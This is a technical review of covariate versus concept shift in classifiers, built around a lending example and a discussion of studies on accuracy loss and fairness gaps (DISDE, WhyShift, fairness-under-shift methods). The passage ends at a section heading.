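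Simpler procedures can fail to separate the lender's two branches. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that standard two-sample tests can't directly test a conditional distribution such as P(Y|X). It suggests testing for label shift first and, if there is none, testing whether the joint distribution of inputs and labels has changed. But the overall repayment rate fell from 47.5% to 43% in both of the lender's branches, so a first step that looked only at this rate couldn't separate them. The second step wouldn't separate them either, because the joint distribution also changes in both.

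It also suggests comparing the inputs within each label. This can rule out label shift, but it can't distinguish covariate shift from concept shift. Thin records made up 32% of group B's repayers in the source, but they make up 56% in the new city and 24% in the mill town, so the mix has changed in both places.

The paper also discusses using easily obtained substitutes for true labels, such as rules of thumb or other models' predictions. This is risky for detecting concept shift because if the substitute model learned from old loans, it will label thin records as 60% good in the mill town as well, and the shift will stay hidden.

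### Variables that nobody recorded

Whether a change is a covariate shift or a concept shift depends on what the lender writes down, as the earlier example with unrecorded group membership showed. Suppose that people with thin records are of two kinds. Those with seasonal jobs repay 40% of the time, and those with permanent jobs repay 80%. In the source the two kinds are equally common, so thin-record borrowers as a whole repay 60% of the time. In a tourist resort 90% of them have seasonal jobs, and the rate falls to

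0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44

When seasonal workers become a larger share of applicants, a lender that doesn't ask about jobs sees the same kind of applicant repaying less often, which is a concept shift. A lender that does ask sees a covariate shift, because seasonal workers still repay 40% of the time and permanent workers 80%. Both descriptions of these applicants are correct.

If the lender records everyone's job type, it can also give its old thin-record loans weights of 1.8 and 0.2 and predict the 44% in advance. It can score the two kinds of worker separately and approve only the permanent ones. Without job type, the lender would weight all its old thin-record loans equally and predict 60%.

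In this example the hidden variable affects only repayment. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) consider hidden variables that affect both the inputs and the label. If the hidden variable affects only the inputs, and the inputs alone determine the chance of each label, a change in it produces covariate shift. If it affects only the label, and the inputs depend only on the label, a change in it produces label shift. But if it affects both directly, P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can all change. Only the joint distribution of inputs and labels among people with the same value of the hidden variable stays fixed, and nobody can observe that variable.

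In the setup of *Learning When the Concept Shifts* (2024), a hidden common cause makes the best linear model differ from one environment to the next. Without that cause, the setup is ordinary covariate shift. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024) gives the example of two hospitals whose patients differ in demographics that influence both inputs and labels. Neither covariate shift nor label shift corrections would adapt a classifier from one hospital to the other. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (2022) treats the covariate shift and label shift assumptions as causal claims. Background knowledge about how the data arise can therefore support or undermine them, which helps when outcome data are scarce.

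If the lender can't record the hidden variable, it may be able to record a related one, called a proxy. Suppose 80% of thin-record applicants with seasonal jobs rent by the month, compared with 20% of those with permanent jobs. In the source, monthly renters repay 48% of the time and other thin-record applicants 72%. At the resort, 74% of thin-record applicants are monthly renters, so weighting predicts a repayment rate of 0.74 × 0.48 + 0.26 × 0.72 = 54%. The actual rate is 44%, so the proxy cuts the error from 16 points to 10.

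The lender can do better if it knows how the proxy relates to job type. If 80% of seasonal workers and 20% of permanent ones rent monthly, an overall share of 74% means that 90% of the total are seasonal workers, and the predicted rate is then exactly 44%. This requires the 80% and 20% to be the same at the resort, and someone must have measured job type at some point. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* removes the need to measure job type, but it requires either a further variable through which the inputs affect the label or data from several source populations.

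In a simulation, Reddy and colleagues show that a hidden variable can reverse the relationship a model learns. The outcome rose with the input within each environment, but a linear model trained on all the environments together learned the opposite trend. Giving the model summary figures for each environment, such as its average input, corrected the direction of the trend. A proxy for the hidden variable improved the model's predictions further.

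### Inputs that the source lacks

All these methods need overlap. Suppose 10% of group B's applicants in some city have only a foreign credit record, which the lender has never seen, and its classifier approves them. Another 50% have recent defaults, 30% have thin records and 10% have long ones. The weight for foreign records is 0.10/0, which is undefined. If the lender leaves out the applicants with foreign records, it predicts a PPV of 0.27/0.40 = 67.5%. The true PPV is (0.27 + 0.1 × r)/0.5, where r is those applicants' unknown repayment rate, so it could be anywhere from 54% to 74%.

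That range assumes nothing about how people with unseen inputs repay, and the lender can calculate it without any new outcomes. Its width is the share of approved people with unseen inputs, here 20 points. To narrow it, the lender has to find out how people with foreign records repay, or assume that they resemble some other kind of applicant.

Weak overlap causes a milder version of the problem. If only 1% of group B's source applicants had thin records, compared with 40% in the new city, each of their loans would have a weight of 40. Out of 1,000 source applicants, ten would account for 80% of the weighted approvals. The standard error of the predicted PPV would be about 12 points, versus 2.5 points when 250 applicants had thin records. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that the guarantees for training with importance weights typically become meaningless when the weights have no upper limit.

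Without overlap, the lender can't tell whether a concept shift has occurred, because foreign records have no source risk to compare with. If their repayment rate in the city is 50%, the lender could assign them any source risk from 0 to 1, and their contribution to the average difference in risk could be anything from 0 to 5 points. Chen and Xia proved that this ambiguity is general.

Their replacement, which compares label probabilities within pairs of similar source and target inputs, avoids the ambiguity but gives the same value for the lender's two branches. In the mill town, 25% of people are in pairs whose repayment rates differ by 0.18, which gives 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.045. In the new city, 15% of people are in pairs that match a long record with a thin one, and their repayment rates differ by 0.30, which gives 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045. To tell the branches apart, the lender would also need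 their companion measure of how far the inputs moved. This is zero in the mill town, so each person there has a partner with the same kind of record and the 0.045 can only be concept shift.

The measure is also hard to estimate from real data, because the estimate compares the actual labels of paired people. Two people with thin records and a 60% chance of repaying will have different outcomes 48% of the time, even if nothing has changed. For group B as a whole, the estimate would be about 0.33 with no shift of any kind. It would also be about 0.33 in the mill town, and 0.36 in the new city, where there is no concept shift. Chen and Xia prove that the excess over the true value is zero when the inputs fully determine the label. Otherwise it has a limit that depends on how unpredictable the labels are, and in lending they are very unpredictable.

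One of their practical tests came from a contest to predict how well enzymes withstand heat. They trained a network on 60 enzyme families and applied it to 120 others. The error limit they calculated for each family generally followed the actual error, and the concept shift term was large. They conclude that concept shift is why thousands of contestants failed to find a model that worked on new families. But the inputs also differed between families, and their measure of concept shift includes some of that difference, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure each kind of shift caused.

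## How much of the accuracy lost in real data comes from covariate shift?

Covariate shift usually accounts for less than half of the lost accuracy, at least when the loss is large and the classifier uses tabular data about people or traffic. But in some cases it has lowered a classifier's accuracy by 5 to 11 points. The share also depends on how one divides a drop between two shifts that happened together.

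### Splitting a drop in accuracy

The main studies of this question use distribution shift decomposition (DISDE), which Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) introduced in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. DISDE needs true outcomes from the target, but only enough to test a classifier, not to train one.

We can compare error rates at an input x only if x occurs in both populations. Cai and colleagues therefore compare them over a common mix of inputs, C(x), which is proportional to P_S(x) · P_T(x) / (P_S(x) + P_T(x)). The common mix consists mostly of the kinds of people who are frequent in both source and target, and it leaves out anyone found in only one. If e_S(x) and e_T(x) are the classifier's error rates at x in the source and the target, the rise in error is the sum of three parts:

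inputs, first part = Σ [C(x) − P_S(x)] · e_S(x)

concept shift = Σ C(x) · [e_T(x) − e_S(x)]

inputs, second part = Σ [P_T(x) − C(x)] · e_T(x)

Each part changes either the mix or the outcomes and keeps the other fixed. The first changes the mix from the source mix to the common mix, the second changes the outcomes, and the third changes the mix from the common mix to the target mix.

The lender's two branches are a good test because their confusion matrices were identical. In the new city, group B's common mix is about 53% recent defaults, 32% thin records and 15% long ones. In the mill town the mix never changed, so the common mix matches the source's. The third row shows a branch with the new city's applicants and the mill town's repayment rates.

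| Group B | Accuracy lost | Inputs, first part | Concept shift | Inputs, second part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New city | 4.5 points | 2.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Mill town | 4.5 points | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Both shifts | 11.7 points | 2.5 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

DISDE separates the first two branches correctly. In the third, it attributes half of the loss to concept shift, but that figure depends partly on convention. If we changed the applicants before the repayment rates, concept shift would account for 7.2 of the 11.7 points, or 62%. In the opposite order, it would account for 4.5 points, or 38%. The common mix gives a share between the two. Cai and colleagues report that other reasonable choices of common mix led to similar conclusions in their data, but we shouldn't rely much on a share close to half.

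With many inputs, the lender would estimate the common mix by training a model to tell source cases from target cases in an equal pool of both. The lender would then weight each source case by the model's estimated probability that it came from the target, and each target case by the estimated probability that it came from the source. Cases that could plausibly have come from either population therefore count most. Unlike importance weights, these weights never exceed 1.

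DISDE's shared distribution gives no weight to inputs that the source lacks, such as foreign credit records, and DISDE counts any loss on them in the second of its two input terms. So some of the loss that it attributes to inputs may not be covariate shift.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts whose causes they knew. They trained a model on census records from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs, and deliberately left out education. Accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. DISDE correctly attributed a substantial part of the loss to concept shift, since a variable that affects employment was missing. When they added education and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

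They also trained employment models on samples with too many young people and tested them on the general population. One sample contained nobody over 25. The model trained on it was 66% accurate on the general population, and DISDE attributed the drop in accuracy to inputs that were rare or missing in training. A new model trained on more people of all ages reached 73%. The other sample included older people, but too few of them. The model trained on that sample was 69% accurate, and reweighting the existing records raised accuracy to 80%.

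Reweighting old records did better than collecting new ones, which is odd because both models were tested on the same general population. The training samples may have differed in size. But the 11-point gain shows that much of the loss in the second case was regret, which a better fit could recover. Older people's employment was harder to predict, but not as hard as the first model's results suggested.

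### From California to Puerto Rico

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied DISDE on a larger scale in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, which introduced a set of test cases called WhyShift. In their most detailed case, they predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000. They trained a model on 20,000 Californians using XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, and tested it on people in Puerto Rico.

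Accuracy was 81.7% in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico, a drop of 10.3 points. (The conference paper's chart shows 81.4% and 71.8%, but its caption also gives the drop as 10.3, which matches only the first pair.) DISDE attributed 89% of the drop, about 9.2 points, to concept shift and the remaining 1.1 points to differences in recorded inputs such as age, occupation and hours worked.

To find out which people accounted for the 9.2 points, Liu and colleagues fitted one model to each place, both over the common mix, and used a small decision tree to find where the two models disagreed most. The largest disagreement was over college-educated women over 30 who worked roughly full time in fields such as management, finance, law and education. These jobs usually require good communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so the researchers suspected the model was missing information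 about language.

The census survey records how well people speak English, but the standard income dataset omits this variable. The accuracy drop from California to Puerto Rico was 10.3 points without it and 2.1 points with it, so most of the loss came from the omission. Once English ability is included, what looked like a concept shift becomes largely a covariate shift, which reduces accuracy only slightly because the model can take English ability into account.

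Adding English ability brought no significant improvement in South Dakota. Liu and colleagues chose the variable after looking at Puerto Rican outcomes, and they describe the case study as an illustration, not a rigorous analysis. English ability may also stand in for other differences between the two labour markets. Still, adding this one question recovered about 8 points, and Liu and colleagues found that it helped all 22 learning algorithms they tried.

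They also tested a way to choose a small amount of new data to collect. Adding 250 labelled Puerto Ricans from the group the tree had picked out improved accuracy more than adding 250 chosen at random.

### The full testbed

WhyShift has five datasets: three from the census survey, one on traffic accidents and one on taxi rides. Liu and colleagues trained 22 algorithms with 200 settings each for every source and target, for a total of more than 86,000 models. They then picked seven cases to cover a wide range of shifts. The last column below is the share of the loss left for inputs after subtracting the reported shares.

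| Prediction | Source and target | Accuracy lost (points) | Share from concept shift | Points from inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 1.1 |
| Recent change of address | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 1.5 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 6.3 |
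| Severe traffic accident | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 8.6 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 and 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 5.6 |
| Income over $50,000 | Younger and older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 11.2 |

Covariate shift could substantially reduce accuracy even where concept shift caused most of the loss. It reduced the accident classifier's accuracy more in Oregon than both shifts together reduced the change-of-address classifier's accuracy in Hawaii.

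Liu and colleagues built the last case because covariate shift was prominent in only one of their natural settings, the comparison of different years. They took Californians from a single dataset and drew 80% of the source from people aged 25 or younger and 80% of the target from older people. The relation between inputs and income should be the same in two samples from the same state, and DISDE correctly detected no concept shift. The change in ages alone lowered accuracy by 11.2 points.

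They conclude that existing methods for making models robust still perform badly under covariate shift. This may be too harsh. Few people under 25 earn more than $50,000, so a model can be right about most of them by always predicting that they don't, and no method could make older people's incomes equally easy to predict. We can't tell from the 11.2-point drop how much of the loss was avoidable.

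The type of shift also affected how well source accuracy predicted target accuracy. A straight line fitted across all the models explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy in the age case and 75% for New York in 2010 and 2017, but between 4% and 51% in the other five cases. So under covariate shift a lender can choose its best model on source data with some confidence, but under concept shift the models' ranking may change on target data.

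### What the 87% figure covers

Across the wider set of source and target pairs, Liu and colleagues found that concept shift caused over half of the loss in 87.2% of the pairs that lost more than 8 points of accuracy. It caused over 60% of the loss in 70.2% of them. (The introduction to the same paper rounds the main figure down to 80%, or uses an older one.)

The paper gives the number of these badly affected pairs as 169, but this looks like a mistake. Elsewhere it gives 169 as the number of possible pairs, which is correct because three census tasks have 50 possible targets each, the accident data have 13, and the taxi data and the comparison of years have 3 each. No whole number out of 169 gives 87.2%, but 41 out of 47 does, and 33 out of 47 gives 70.2%, so probably only 47 pairs lost more than 8 points.

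Because of the cutoff, the finding covers only the worst failures, perhaps a quarter of the pairs. The cutoff excluded the one natural case in the table where covariate shift accounted for most of the loss, because that loss was only 6.4 points. If covariate shift tends to cause moderate losses and concept shift severe ones, a study limited to severe losses will make covariate shift look rarer than it is. About 8 of the 47 pairs had a concept share between 50% and 60%, so a different way of splitting the drop could have attributed most of it to covariate shift instead.

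In November 2024 Liu and colleagues revised the paper and renamed it *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*. The revision uses 60,000 model configurations instead of 86,000 and focuses on methods for unbalanced data and on distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model to do well on the worst population within some distance of the source. These methods did no better than ordinary ones, and the choice of underlying model and its settings mattered more than the details of the robust method. The main finding about shifts, that concept shift is the most prevalent type, did not change.

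A larger study from October 2024 suggests that severe concept shift is concentrated in a minority of pairs. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested every ordered pair of 51 places on each of the three census tasks, 7,650 pairs in all. They turned each person's record into a sentence, used a language model to convert the sentence into numbers, and trained a small neural network on those numbers. They then adjusted the network using only 32 labelled people from the target place.

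On the health insurance task, this adjustment improved performance by an average of 5.4 points in the 500 worst pairs and 1.2 points across all 2,550, so the other 2,050 pairs gained only about 0.2 points on average. The gain doesn't directly measure concept shift, because labels from 32 people can't correct all of it, but Zeng and colleagues found larger gains where DISDE showed more concept shift. For most pairs of states, there seems to have been little that so few labels could correct.

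They also gave the network Wikipedia's description of each state's economy, which raised the average F1 score (a combination of PPV and the true positive rate) by 1.4 points on the insurance task. This fits the view that models of census data perform worse because they lack context, though the gain is much smaller than the one from English ability in Puerto Rico.

The 2026 experiments by Chen and Xia and by Nguyen and colleagues don't answer this question, because neither measured how much each of the two shifts contributed to a naturally occurring loss of accuracy. Studies of lost accuracy also leave out harmless shifts, like the one in Nguyen and colleagues' census data.

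### Does the other census study disagree?

Chen and colleagues, whose bounds on fairness gaps came up earlier, seem to have found the opposite, since the inputs had much higher shift scores than the label when they compared US states. Differences in the data can't explain the disagreement, because both studies report 1,599,229 records from the same census survey and predict whether income exceeds $50,000.

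The test Chen and colleagues used, from *Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2021), checks whether each variable has the same distribution as before given all the others. It was designed to find sensors that an attacker has taken over. An attacker can replay yesterday's readings from one sensor, and they will look normal by themselves but won't fit the readings from neighbouring sensors. When the test is applied to the label, the other variables are the inputs, so the label's score concerns P(Y|X), which is what changes in a concept shift. The score can therefore reflect a concept shift even when the overall share of high earners stays the same.

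DISDE measures the accuracy lost to changes in P(Y|X), while Chen and colleagues' scores measure the size of the changes themselves. These can differ greatly. Suppose a model correctly predicts income for 80% of people in each of two trades. In another state, the trades' shares change from 50% each to 90% and 10%, and the model's accuracy falls to 77% in both. All 3 points of lost accuracy come from concept shift, because the mix of trades makes no difference when the model is equally accurate on both. Yet by KL divergence, the change in inputs is about 136 times as large as the change in outcomes.

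The scores may not be comparable with each other either. The statistic that Kulinski and colleagues recommend depends on how steeply the log of the density changes along each variable, so it depends on the variable's units. If the census recorded working time in minutes instead of hours, that variable's score would be 3,600 times smaller. If Chen and colleagues used this statistic, the ratio between the scores for race and for a yes-or-no label is hard to interpret.

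Liu and colleagues' headline figure also covers only pairs with severe losses, while a score for US states in general mostly reflects ordinary pairs, in which a model may lose little. Both findings can therefore be true. Covariate shift may be a fair approximation of how the data change between two typical states, and concept shift may still be the main reason a model fails in Puerto Rico.

The findings on change over time also differ, but the studies predicted different outcomes. Chen and colleagues predicted whether income was above a fixed cutoff, and found that the label had shifted more than the inputs between 2014 and 2018. Liu and colleagues predicted public health insurance coverage, and found that shifts in the inputs caused most of the accuracy loss in New York between 2010 and 2017.

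For the question of lost accuracy, DISDE is the better guide, since it measures the loss directly.

### Images and text

Researchers generally expect the opposite pattern in images and text. Liu and colleagues argue that a photograph usually contains everything a person needs to label it. If people in every country would call a given picture a dog, P(Y|X) can't change much unless the labelling is careless. A census record, by contrast, leaves out most of what determines someone's income, and those missing factors can differ from place to place. Zeng and colleagues make the same argument.

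This is plausible for dogs, but less so for labels that depend on judgment. Two groups of moderators may disagree about whether the same comment is offensive, and so label it differently. That would be concept shift, even though the data include the whole comment.

Cai and colleagues measured the sources of accuracy loss in classifiers that identify land use from satellite images. The classifiers were trained on images taken before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onward, which came from a different mix of regions. No two images are identical, so the training and test sets had no raw inputs in common. The researchers therefore applied DISDE to the features that each neural network had learned. For an ordinary network, most of the lost accuracy came from a change in the mix of features, as is usually expected.

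They then tested DANN, which aligns the features of source and target cases. DANN reduced the loss from the mix of features, but the loss from concept shift grew, and it did no better on the new images than the ordinary network. The same problem arises in Zhao and colleagues' example with numbers on a line. So the split between input shift and concept shift in images depends partly on the features the network learned.

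The expected difference between images and tables also affected which shifts researchers studied. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found a lack of benchmarks for shifts in tabular data, with one notable exception that had five tasks, only two of them tabular. Much of the evidence that robust methods help with shifts therefore came from data where concept shift was probably rare, and may not apply to a lender.

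### Groups within one population

The same question arises between subgroups. Liu and colleagues took five datasets that fairness researchers often use, including COMPAS and the census income data. For each, they trained a model on the largest group by sex and race and tested it on the smallest. In one dataset, for example, they trained on white men and tested on non-white women. They measured relative regret:

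relative regret = (error of the transferred model / error of the best model for the new group) − 1

If the transferred model misclassifies 16.5% of non-white women, and the best model for them misclassifies 15%, the relative regret is 10%. Relative regret was small in all five datasets, which Liu and colleagues take to mean that the relation between inputs and labels is largely the same across these groups.

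Low regret shows only that the best decision is usually the same for both groups, or that the wrong one is only slightly less accurate. It doesn't show that people with the same features have the same true risk in both groups, which predictive parity depends on. Suppose people with thin credit records repay 90% of the time in one group and 60% in another. The most accurate decision is to approve them in both groups, so a model trained on the first group has no regret in the second. But if the lender approves only people with thin records, its PPV is 90% in the first group and 60% in the second.

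### From accuracy to PPV gaps

The shares measured for accuracy don't carry over to PPV, because PPV leaves out everyone with a negative prediction. Suppose that in the new city, where group B's PPV fell by 9 points, people with recent defaults, whom the lender refuses, also began to repay 40% of the time instead of 20%. Accuracy would then fall by 14.5 points, from 77.5% to 63%, and DISDE would attribute 73% of the loss to concept shift. But PPV would still be 66%, and the entire 9-point drop would come from covariate shift. An analyst who saw only the split for accuracy would wrongly attribute the gap in predictive parity mainly to concept shift.

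A concept shift can also lower accuracy without creating a PPV gap between groups. If a recession reduced approved applicants' chance of repaying by the same amount in both groups, both PPVs would fall by that amount. A smaller change in inputs that affected only one group would lower overall accuracy less but harm predictive parity more.

Liu and colleagues report average accuracy, accuracy in the worst-off group, and the F1 score averaged over both labels. None of these measures how much of a PPV gap comes from inputs. But DISDE works with any measure of error, so a lender could apply it separately to the approved members of each group and count each default as an error. In the branch with both of the lender's shifts, group B's PPV falls from 75% to 51.6%. DISDE would attribute 11.1 points of that drop to inputs and 12.3 to concept shift, while the weighted prediction in the last section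 gave 9 and 14.4. If group A's PPV stayed at 75%, the gap between the groups would split the same way.

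## How far did subgroup gaps move in experiments with shifted inputs?

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) reports the widest gap. Its dermatology model's accuracy differed by 1 point between adult age groups in the United States, 13 points in Colombia and 21 points in Australia and New Zealand, but several kinds of shift happened at once. When researchers changed only the inputs, gaps usually widened too, though the datasets were small and many of the results appear only in charts. None of these experiments measured PPV by group, so they are only indirect evidence about predictive parity.

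### Making a covariate shift on purpose

Researchers can create a covariate shift within one dataset by using only the inputs to divide records between the source and target samples. People with the same inputs then have the same chance of label 1 in both samples. Liu and colleagues did this by splitting Californians by age.

In *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, Ashkan Rezaei and colleagues used four public datasets: 6,167 criminal defendants from the COMPAS data, 1,000 German loan applicants, 1,885 people in a survey of drug use, and 452 people tested for irregular heartbeats. For each dataset they calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum of the inputs that varies most from person to person. They drew 40% of the records as the source, favouring people near a chosen point along this component, then another 40% from the remainder as the target. In the mildest setting,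 both draws favoured the same region. In the strongest, the centre of the source region was 1.5 units from the centre of the target region, and the source region was a third as wide.

In *Fairness under Covariate Shift*, Shreyas Havaldar and colleagues used a similar procedure on the drug and heartbeat data, on 2,213 people from the Adult census dataset, and on 2,185 American communities. They weighted each record in proportion to e^(γc), where c is its position along the component and γ is the strength of the shift. They used these weights to draw 40% of the records as the target and kept the rest for training.

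Their usual shift strength, γ = 10, leaves very little overlap between the training and target data. Moving one standard deviation along the component multiplies a record's weight by at least e^10, or about 22,000, so the target must have been close to the 40% of people who scored highest on that component. This is still a covariate shift, but the classifier has to make predictions about people unlike those it was trained on, which is a different problem from a change in the proportions of familiar groups.

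In both designs the source data changes with the strength of the shift, so the researchers trained a new classifier for each strength. A wider gap at a stronger shift may therefore come from the new mix of people or from a worse classifier.

### Damage to existing classifiers

On the German loan data, Rezaei and colleagues measured the gap between men's and women's true positive rates for two fairness methods that had equalised those rates in the source. One method sets separate thresholds for each group after training, and the other adds a fairness constraint during training. For both methods, the gap in the target grew overall as the shift got stronger, which can happen because a correction fitted to one mix of repayers may not work for another.

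The COMPAS results were less uniform. The gap grew with the shift for the method with separate thresholds, but a classifier with no fairness correction had almost as small a gap as the best method. Rezaei and colleagues infer that this shift favoured fairness, which is possible because a change in inputs can move two groups' rates closer together or further apart.

Small samples also inflate these gaps. The heartbeat target has about 181 people. If half are women and half have an irregular heartbeat, each true positive rate is estimated from about 45 people. Two groups with the same real rate of 70% would then differ by about 8 points on average by chance, and averaging the absolute gap over ten repetitions doesn't remove this inflation.

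Havaldar and colleagues measured mainly equalized odds. On the Adult data, they tested adversarial debiasing, a fairness method that trains a classifier while a second network tries to guess each person's group from what the classifier has learned. Its error and its equalized odds gap both rose sharply as γ went from 0 to 10 to 20. They also compared several methods' accuracy gaps between men and women at γ = 10:

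| Method | Error | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 17.7% | 5.8 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| Training to be fair under any reweighting of the source | 22.5% | 6.1 |
| Importance weighting, first version | 20.8% | 4.4 |
| Importance weighting, second version | 19.4% | 6.7 |
| *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* | 33.6% | 11.9 |
| *Fairness under Covariate Shift* | 14.8% | 3.0 |

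The comparison has no figures for unshifted data, so we can't tell how much of the ordinary network's 5.8-point gap came from the shift. Its accuracy on the Adult data may have differed between men and women even without the shift.

### What the adapted methods recovered

Rezaei and colleagues' method is deliberately cautious about unfamiliar people. Before any fairness correction, its predicted log-odds are

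log-odds of label 1 = (source share / target share) × ordinary linear score

If the linear score alone would give someone an 88% chance of repaying, but people like them are a tenth as common in the source as in the target, the method lowers the prediction to 55%. To enforce fairness without target labels, it assumes the worst-case labels consistent with the source data, estimates the gap in true positive rates under those labels, and adjusts a penalty until the estimated gap is zero.

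The method had the smallest gap in 10 of 12 tests (four datasets at three strengths). In four of those, its error was also no higher than the best competitor's. It was sensitive to the estimated ratio of source to target shares, which the researchers calculated from only two principal components.

Havaldar and colleagues' method instead encourages confident predictions. It adds two terms to the ordinary training loss. One penalises unsure predictions on unlabelled target cases, most heavily on cases that are rare in the source. The other penalises differences between groups in the features the network calculates for target cases.

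A bound on the target loss justifies the confidence term. The target loss is at most the source loss plus ε times the weighted uncertainty, where ε is the largest ratio of a label's true probability to its predicted probability. If the model gives a 1% chance to something that happens half the time, ε is at least 50, so the bound is weak when the model is confidently wrong. Havaldar and colleagues checked for such errors by comparing their classifier's probabilities with those of a classifier trained on target data, and found ratios above 5 for at most four cases in each comparison.

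The confidence term is a poor fit for lending, where many outcomes are uncertain even with a perfect model. If an applicant with little credit history has a 60% chance of repaying, the term still rewards a score near 100%. A lender that used such scores to forecast its PPV would overestimate how many borrowers repay.

On the Adult data, most of the improvement came from this term, which reduced the error from 23.8% to 14.8% and the equalized odds gap from 13.1 to 7.5 points. Removing the term that matches the two groups raised the gap only to 9.1 points, and results varied by about 3 points from run to run. Much of the gap therefore seems to have come from a poor fit to the target, and better predictions reduced it.

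Some of the smallest gaps may mean little. On the drug data, the method had an equalized odds gap of 0.2 points and an error of 32.9%, which varied by only 0.1 points across 50 runs. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer has a gap of exactly zero and a nearly constant error, so the method may have been giving almost everyone the same answer. On the communities data, a version that treated all target cases alike had a smaller gap than the full method (20 points against 33) but was wrong 46% of the time. Havaldar and colleagues describe it as nearly random.

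Rezaei and colleagues' method did best in their own tests but had the widest accuracy gap in the table above. Havaldar and colleagues attribute this gap to the method's need to estimate how common each kind of input is. They gave each method only 50 unlabelled target cases, while Rezaei and colleagues had between 181 and about 2,470. A lender with thousands of new application forms is closer to the conditions in Rezaei and colleagues' tests.

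### When only one group's inputs shift

Havaldar and colleagues also tested asymmetric shifts, like the one in the lender's new city, by applying their weights to one group and splitting the other at random. Errors were lower for all the methods than when both groups shifted, but the damage to equalized odds was greater. We would expect greater damage from the lender's example, because when only one group shifts, no shift in the other can offset its effect on the gap.

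Their analysis also explains why a popular fairness method can fail here. Suppose a network learns features that make the two groups look alike in the target. Group A hasn't changed, so the source has plenty of labelled examples of its members. Group B's new members now have features similar to group A's, so the classifier scores them as it learned to score group A. If the groups' true risks differ, the predictions are accurate for group A but not for group B.

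On the drug data, a network that matched the groups in this way had an error of 35.9% and an equalized odds gap of 7.6 points. Adding the confidence term reduced the error to 31.9% and the gap to 0.6 points. On the heartbeat data, the gap fell only from 8.0 to 7.1 points, a change well within the variation between runs.

The labels in these tests were fixed for people with the same inputs and group, but the classifier didn't receive the group as an input. If the groups' true risks differed, part of the shift was a concept shift relative to the classifier's inputs, as it was for the bank that didn't record group membership.

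### Leaving out inputs that become unreliable

In *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021) draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and mark which variables may change between populations. They then keep only inputs for which the chance of each label stays fixed.

Their first test simulates flu diagnosis from age group, exposure to the virus, and body temperature. Clinics differ in the ages of their patients and in how accurately they measure temperature. If half the patients have flu, and an accurate thermometer shows a fever in 90% of them and in 10% of the others, then 90% of patients with a fever reading have flu. If an inaccurate thermometer shows a fever in 60% of patients with flu and 40% of the others, only 60% of patients with a fever reading have flu. The difference between clinics is therefore a concept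 shift for a model that uses all three inputs, but a covariate shift for a model that uses only age and exposure.

The simulation had 50 pairs of source and target datasets, with 2,000 patients in each. As the shift grew, an ordinary classifier lost accuracy. A classifier without temperature kept its accuracy but violated equalized odds more than the ordinary one did. Adding a fairness constraint on the source data reduced the violation with little loss of accuracy. When the shift was small, the constrained classifier was less accurate than the ordinary one because it did not use temperature, which was still a useful input.

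Singh and colleagues measure a violation as the largest difference between one group's rate and the overall rate, which complicates the result. With two groups, this equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the larger group's share. The groups are about equal in size in the source, so a 10-point gap counts as 5 points. At the strongest shift, one group makes up 94% of patients and the same gap counts as 9.4. For the classifier without temperature, each group's true and false positive rates can't change in this simulation, so any growth in its violation comes from the change in group sizes.

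The second test used 24,852 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients, to predict sudden kidney injury. Singh and colleagues split the stays at random, then removed half the women from the source, which lowered their share from 40% to 25%. In half of the target stays, they replaced the result of an important blood test with the average value.

| Classifier | Largest violation of equalized odds (points) | Area under the precision-recall curve |
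|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 4.0 | 0.626 |
| Without the blood test | 3.7 | 0.651 |
| All inputs, with fairness constraint | 1.9 | 0.620 |
| Without the blood test, with fairness constraint | 1.9 | 0.645 |

Leaving out the blood test to adapt to the shift improved predictions but barely changed the violation. An ordinary fairness constraint on the source data halved the violation whether or not the classifier used the test. Because men are 60% of the target, the violations correspond to gaps between the sexes of roughly 7 points without the constraint and 3 with it. The table has no results for unshifted data, so it doesn't show how far the shift moved the gap.

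The method's guarantee covers few of the shifts that matter to a lender. For equalized odds, it requires that the chance of each label given the chosen inputs, and the mix of those inputs among people with each label, stay fixed within each group. By Bayes' rule, the odds of repaying at a given input equal the group's overall odds multiplied by the ratio of that input's frequency among repayers to its frequency among defaulters. If the odds at each input and this ratio both stay fixed, so must the group's overall odds and its whole mix of inputs. When group membership is one of the chosen inputs, as in both tests, the guarantee therefore covers only changes in the sizes of the groups. Singh and colleagues say that their approach excludes shifts in direct causes of the outcome.

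Under such a shift, a fixed classifier's PPV in each group can't change either. The guarantee doesn't cover the lender's new city, because the records within group B changed there.

### Changing only the sizes of the groups

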